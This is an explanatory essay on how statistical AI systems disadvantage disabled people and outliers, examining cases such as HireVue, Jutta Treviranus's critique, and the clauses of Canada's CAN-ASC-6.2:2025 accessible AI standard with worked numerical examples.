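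HireVue sold software that assessed recorded job interviews, partly by tone of voice and facial movement. The software compared applicants with employees whom the client firm had rewarded and promoted. Jim Fruchterman and Joan Mellea, whose 2018 report Whittaker and colleagues quote, wrote that the method "massively discriminates" against people whose disabilities affect the face or voice, such as stroke survivors. They inferred this from how the product worked, not from a count of rejected applicants. HireVue said in 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces.

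Whittaker and colleagues object that no scientific evidence links a person's facial features or tone of voice to competence at work. If they are right, including more disabled people in the data would not make the test valid for anyone. The American Civil Liberties Union has made a complaint about Aon, another seller of hiring tests, but the claims in that complaint are allegations.

Trewin and colleagues report that people in Idaho with cognitive and learning disabilities had their healthcare benefits reduced because of biased AI, and that the dispute reached a federal appeals court in 2015. The researchers do not explain whether the bias came from the data, the formula or the way officials used it.

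### What disabled participants reported

The 2019 paper grew out of an October 2018 workshop where 40 people, including disabled people, advocates and researchers, discussed AI in employment, education, public safety and healthcare. They mostly described what might go wrong, so the paper is more useful for deciding what researchers should test than for estimating how often the harm occurs.

One participant had watched a dishevelled man pacing and muttering in an airport lounge. Software might have flagged him as a threat, though he could have been autistic, anxious or afraid of flying. The participants also worried that software would classify deaf signers' strong facial expressions as anger, or flag someone with a prosthetic leg as carrying a hidden weapon because of an unusual walk. A system that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from pauses in speech could misdiagnose people who speak haltingly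 for other reasons.

They also saw benefits. Developers could train a security system to treat hand flapping and sign language as normal behaviour. Image recognition could help a blind person find a police officer or detect someone impersonating an officer.

Trewin and colleagues add that a bias test that puts all disabled applicants in one category can miss such problems. Suppose half of all applicants pass an online test, but 10 of 100 disabled applicants cannot complete it because they use only a keyboard. If half of the other 90 pass, the pass rate for disabled applicants is 45%, which is 5 percentage points below everyone else's. The pass rate in a group of 100 typically varies by about that much by chance, so an auditor could easily dismiss the gap.

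Checking the keyboard users' results separately would reveal the problem, because ten people in a row would fail a fair test of this kind only about once in 1,000 times. This check works only when several applicants share the same arrangement.

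## The Canadian standard and other remedies she has proposed

Treviranus thinks that most safeguards against harmful AI have the same weakness as AI, because the people who apply them also reason from large numbers. Before approving a system, an assessor typically estimates how many people it might harm and whether the benefits outweigh that harm. In *The AI Magnifying Mirror*, she argues that such tests fail to protect very small minorities because there are too few of them to reach the threshold for protection, their complaints look like anecdotes, and the majority's gains outweigh their losses.

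Suppose hiring software saves 9,990 applicants an hour each and wrongly excludes ten others. An assessor who considers each exclusion as bad as 500 lost hours will count 5,000 hours of harm against 9,990 of benefit and approve the software. It would fail only if the assessor rated each exclusion at about 1,000 hours or more. Perfectly representative data would not change the result. An assessor could instead limit the harm allowed to any one person, rather than add up everyone's gains and losses.

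Thresholds can also miss small harms that build up. Suppose someone deals with 50 minor automated systems a year, such as chatbots and identity checks, and each failure wastes two hours. A typical user, whom the systems fail 2% of the time, loses about two hours a year. Someone they fail 40% of the time loses about 40 hours. A regulator who examined only systems whose failures waste a day or more would examine none of the 50.

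On This is HCD, Treviranus called the European Union's AI Act the most advanced regulation so far, but complained that it "only considers high impact systems". That is too sweeping, because the Act also bans some uses outright and sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models. It counts hiring software as high-risk, so it does cover job applicants. Her complaint is fairer for minor systems like the 50 above. The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect either. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

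### What the standard requires

Treviranus has helped write rules meant to close these gaps. According to OCAD University, she chaired the technical committee for CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, a national standard that the federal body Accessibility Standards Canada released on 3 December 2025. The other 16 members included people from Adobe, Statistics Canada and the European Disability Forum.

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) includes Treviranus's definition of statistical discrimination almost unchanged, with the claim that such discrimination "cannot be addressed by ensuring proportional representation in data". The committee added that statistical reasoning is inaccurate or wrong for people who are not statistically average. Taken literally, this would apply to nearly everyone, since Daniels found no airman who was average on all ten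 of his measurements.

The main protection, clause 11.2.6, prohibits an organisation from subjecting disabled people to AI-assisted decisions unless those people understand, consent and have an equivalent alternative. The alternative must match the AI process in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience, so a paper form that takes six weeks longer would not qualify. The clause applies however accurate the system is, so it protects people whose problems no test has detected.

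Under clause 11.2.1, organisations must give priority to the risks for disabled people and may not base an assessment only on the majority. That would rule out adding up the hours in the hiring example, but the committee did not specify how much extra weight the ten excluded people should get. Clause 11.2.2 covers cumulative harm and also forbids organisations to delay protecting people from serious or irreversible harm because they cannot quantify the risk. This directly counters the argument that rare harms are only anecdotes.

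Clause 12.4.2 requires planners, developers, operators and governing bodies to have the expertise to recognise when some people should not be subject to AI-assisted decisions because they are outliers. It does not ban such decisions or give a method for recognising these people. In an annex, the committee gives the example of face-recognition data from 100,000 people, more than 90% of them without disabilities. An airline could use the data to help flight attendants check passport photos if staff can identify passengers themselves without delay. A landlord should not use it to control a door if there is no human oversight and no other way in. The annex also advises against using AI for decisions about people so unlike those in the data that its output would be meaningless, but the annex is only informative, so organisations can comply with the standard without following it.

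Clause 12.8.2 requires each organisation to keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions, barriers and reports of unfair treatment, including those from low-impact decisions. Ten complaints about ten different obstacles would be visible together. But nobody could tell from one organisation's registry that 50 organisations had each taken a few hours of the same person's time. To track such effects, somebody would have to build a common monitoring system, and organisations would have to submit their records to it.

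An organisation may include a complaint in the registry only if the person consents and the organisation can make the complaint anonymous, but the committee notes that disability data is so distinctive that it easily identifies people. The registry may therefore leave out the most unusual complainants.

### One applicant's way through it

A woman with cerebral palsy might apply for a job at a bank that follows the whole standard. Before buying software to score recorded interviews like hers, the bank must announce its intention publicly, notify national disability organisations, pay disabled people to test the software, and have neutral experts verify that it is accessible and fair. It must also report separately how well the software performs for disabled people. If the software analyses emotions, the bank may not use that feature on disabled applicants. Because the bank cannot know who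 is disabled, the safest course is to switch the feature off for everybody.

When the woman applies, the bank tells her what the software decides, what determines the result and who is accountable for it. She can ask for a decision made without AI or one where a person checks the software's result. If she accepts the software and it rejects her, the bank must tell her how to contest the decision, acknowledge her complaint, give her a timetable and let her appeal against the remedy it offers.

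An earlier draft gave organisations 24 hours to respond to a complaint (Samuels, 2025, *Accessibility And Artificial Intelligence In The Workplace*), but the final text requires only a "timely" response. The applicant may also contest the decision anonymously, though it is hard to see how the bank could reconsider her application without knowing whose it was. If the software later stops meeting the criteria for disabled people, the bank must suspend it until the problem is fixed, and the bank's contract must allow it to withdraw.

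Ontario law places fewer duties on employers. Since January 2026, those with at least 25 employees must generally disclose in public job advertisements that they use AI to select applicants. Lorin MacDonald points out in Canadian HR Reporter's *Does your hiring AI comply with accessibility law, not just privacy law?* (2026) that an applicant who knows about the software may still be unable to use it with a screen reader, or it may treat her disability-related speech as poor communication. Ontario employers must already provide suitable accommodation to selected applicants who ask for it, but under the standard they would offer everyone an alternative before the software assessed them.

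### Groups, human judgement and privacy

The standard requires separate performance figures for disabled people, although Treviranus says they do not form a group in the data. The bank could report 90% accuracy for disabled applicants and learn nothing about a woman whose speech resembles nobody else's. The Inclusive Design Research Centre addresses this problem in its list of AI risks, which recommends separate impact assessments for disabled people but calls them "insufficient" alone. The list also calls for worst-case accuracy figures for subgroups. Its example is an employee who works in short bursts and uses assistive tools. Software may give her a low rating even though her work is good, and managers may mistake the rating for normal variation.

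The two approaches are compatible. Separate figures can reveal problems that many disabled people share, while the right to refuse AI protects people whom the figures miss. But a good result for the group does not excuse an organisation from seeking consent.

A human decision is not necessarily fairer, either. In the field study by Ameri and colleagues, human employers responded less favourably to disabled applicants. To address this, the committee's clause 12.11 requires the person who makes or supervises the decision to have expertise in the needs of disabled people. Organisations that replace human decisions with AI must keep such experts. However, the standard includes no test of expertise, and someone who knows a lot about disability may still misjudge an unfamiliar combination of impairments. The option of a human decision is easier to defend when the problem is obvious. In one of the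 committee's examples, exam-monitoring software might detect a blind student's eye movements, and the student could ask for a human supervisor without penalty.

Opting out can also reveal a disability. In her 2020 talk, Treviranus said that people who have to request special treatment "barter" their privacy for it. Clause 11.4.3 reduces this problem by offering the choice to everyone affected, so that a request need not mention disability. But this helps only if enough people without disabilities also opt out. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are disabled, and 30 of them opt out. If 2% of the others (19 people) also opt out, 61% of those who opt out are disabled, and a recruiter could easily guess why someone did so. If 20% of the others opt out, the share falls to 14%. An applicant who asks for a decision-maker with disability expertise reveals more than one who only opts out.

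The standard is also demanding in some places and vague in others. Organisations must announce every AI system they intend to use and inform national disability organisations, even if the system does not directly affect disabled people. If 1,000 organisations each introduced 20 systems a year, those groups would receive about 80 notices every working day. Organisations must also make systems perform "comparably" for disabled people, but the standard sets no figure for how close the performance has to be. The committee argues that disabled people's needs and the uses of AI vary too much for technical precision, and promises more precise guidance later.

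This vagueness could lead to a problem Treviranus described in an interview on This is HCD. She said a new industry that checks whether AI complies with the rules gives "false assurance" because it misses harm to outliers. Companies can use her standard for such checks too. She also called it a myth that planning for the full range of needs costs more. According to her, economic modelling and long-term evaluations of services show savings in the medium to long term, because systems made for the middle need constant patching. She gave no figures in the interview, and savings from flexible design would not necessarily cover the cost of registries and expert staff.

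### From voluntary standard to regulation

The standard is voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it. Organisations can use the standard "in whole or in part", according to the agency's press release, *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI*. A company could adopt the clauses on staff training and ignore the one on consent.

The standard could still become law. Samuels explains that the agency can recommend its standards to the responsible minister, who can turn them into regulations for federally regulated organisations such as banks, airlines and broadcasters. In November 2025 Samuels thought this might happen soon. In August 2026 Treviranus told This is HCD that the standard was "potentially moving to regulation".

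Official plans offer little support for that hope. As of April 2026, the *Forward Regulatory Plan* for 2026 to 2028 from Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), the ministry responsible, listed eight initiatives, none of which dealt with AI or accessibility standards. In its *2026 to 2027 Departmental Plan* (2026), Accessibility Standards Canada says it will work with federal departments to encourage "voluntary use" of its standards. It is also developing another standard, on AI authoring tools.

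The government has recently taken this step with a different standard, for accessible digital products. *New Amendments To The Accessible Canada Regulations* (Gibson, 2026) describes the December 2025 rules that make it binding. The first duties begin in December 2027, and most duties for some employers with 100 or more staff begin a year later. A large bank would then have to make a new online application form accessible, but the rules do not govern how software scores the answers.

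Buyers could also make the AI standard binding by writing it into contracts. In *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Baker Botts expects the standard to become a baseline for procurement and to influence which company AI policies count as reasonable. Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 includes "promoting an equity-based national AI standard", according to *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, by the law firm Blakes. *From AI for Some to AI for All*, an article from the Canadian Science Policy Centre, welcomes the support but warns that "commitments alone will not deliver inclusive AI" and calls for clear requirements in federal purchasing and funding.

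It is unclear how many organisations have adopted the standard. Accessibility Standards Canada measures its success partly by the number of standards it develops and events it organises, neither of which measures whether anyone follows the standards. It expects other organisations to refer to its standards more often in their accessibility plans, though.

### Changing the data and the tools

Treviranus also wants to change how AI works. In 2020 she described an experiment called the "lawnmower of justice", which cuts the top off the bell curve so that a model has to learn more from unusual examples. For example, if a dataset had 800 central and 200 peripheral examples, removing 600 of the central ones would raise the peripheral share from a fifth to half.

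The lawnmower method would discard 600 of the 1,000 examples. If a developer were using the central group to estimate a percentage near 50%, the typical chance error would double from about 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points. Counting each peripheral example four times would achieve the same balance without discarding any. Neither method adds information about unusual people. After the cut, someone who resembles nobody else would be one example in 400 instead of one in 1,000. If 999 wheelchairs moved forwards and one moved backwards, an equal cut would leave only two examples. Treviranus said her team had found that systems built to value outliers adapt to change and respond to the unexpected, but she gave no measurements and called the lawnmower "a very early model".

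For hiring, she proposes software that looks for skills a firm lacks instead of copies of its successful employees. On This is HCD, she described this as something her centre had been "looking at", without mentioning a finished tool or a trial. The exploration bonus that Li and colleagues tested is related, but it rewards uncertainty about a candidate, not skills the firm lacks. Some skills are missing because the firm does not need them, so somebody still has to decide which ones would be useful. The method also does little for a blind accountant who has the same skills as everyone else and only needs a fair assessment. Treviranus might reply that people who live with barriers develop a resourcefulness that employers undervalue, but the software would need a way to recognise it.

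The inverted word cloud is the most finished of her tools. An ordinary word cloud shows the most common answers to a question in the largest type. In her centre's version, the rarest answers grow and move to the middle. Treviranus uses it in her classes, and the centre has released it as open-source software. A rare answer may be a joke or a spelling mistake. The tool is meant to make people question the habit of following the majority, and it does not change how any AI system makes decisions.

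Her centre is also exploring AI that runs on a person's own device and learns from data that marginalised communities collect, own and govern. Treviranus argues that this would protect people from misuse of their data and make it easier to escape the influence of the majority. The gains from training speech recognisers on disabled people's speech suggest that the idea is promising where people have something in common. Someone with no community of similar people would have to rely on their own recordings or choices. Small communities would need money and technical help to run the system, and would have to agree on who may use the data.

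The Trust Meter comes closest to addressing the problem of the isolated outlier. Treviranus described it as a toolkit, still under development, that would help operators tell when a person or situation is out of distribution, meaning unlike the cases a model was trained on. In those cases, operators should not use AI to make decisions, set priorities or filter choices. The toolkit could help an organisation meet clause 12.4.2, but she reported no test results.

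Any such detector would rely on statistics too, since it has to measure how far a person is from the data. It would also make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are unlike anyone in the data, and the detector finds 80 of them, misses 20, and wrongly flags 5% of the other applicants. About one in seven of the 575 people it flagged would be a real outlier. The false alarms would do little harm if they led to an equally good human decision. They would do more harm if recruiters treated a flag as a warning about the applicant, much as exam-monitoring software flags unusual behaviour as suspicious.

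The 20 missed people would be worse off because the operator would have a reason to trust the AI's decision about them. Treviranus's friend could be one of them if the detector registered a wheelchair at a crossing but not which way it was moving.
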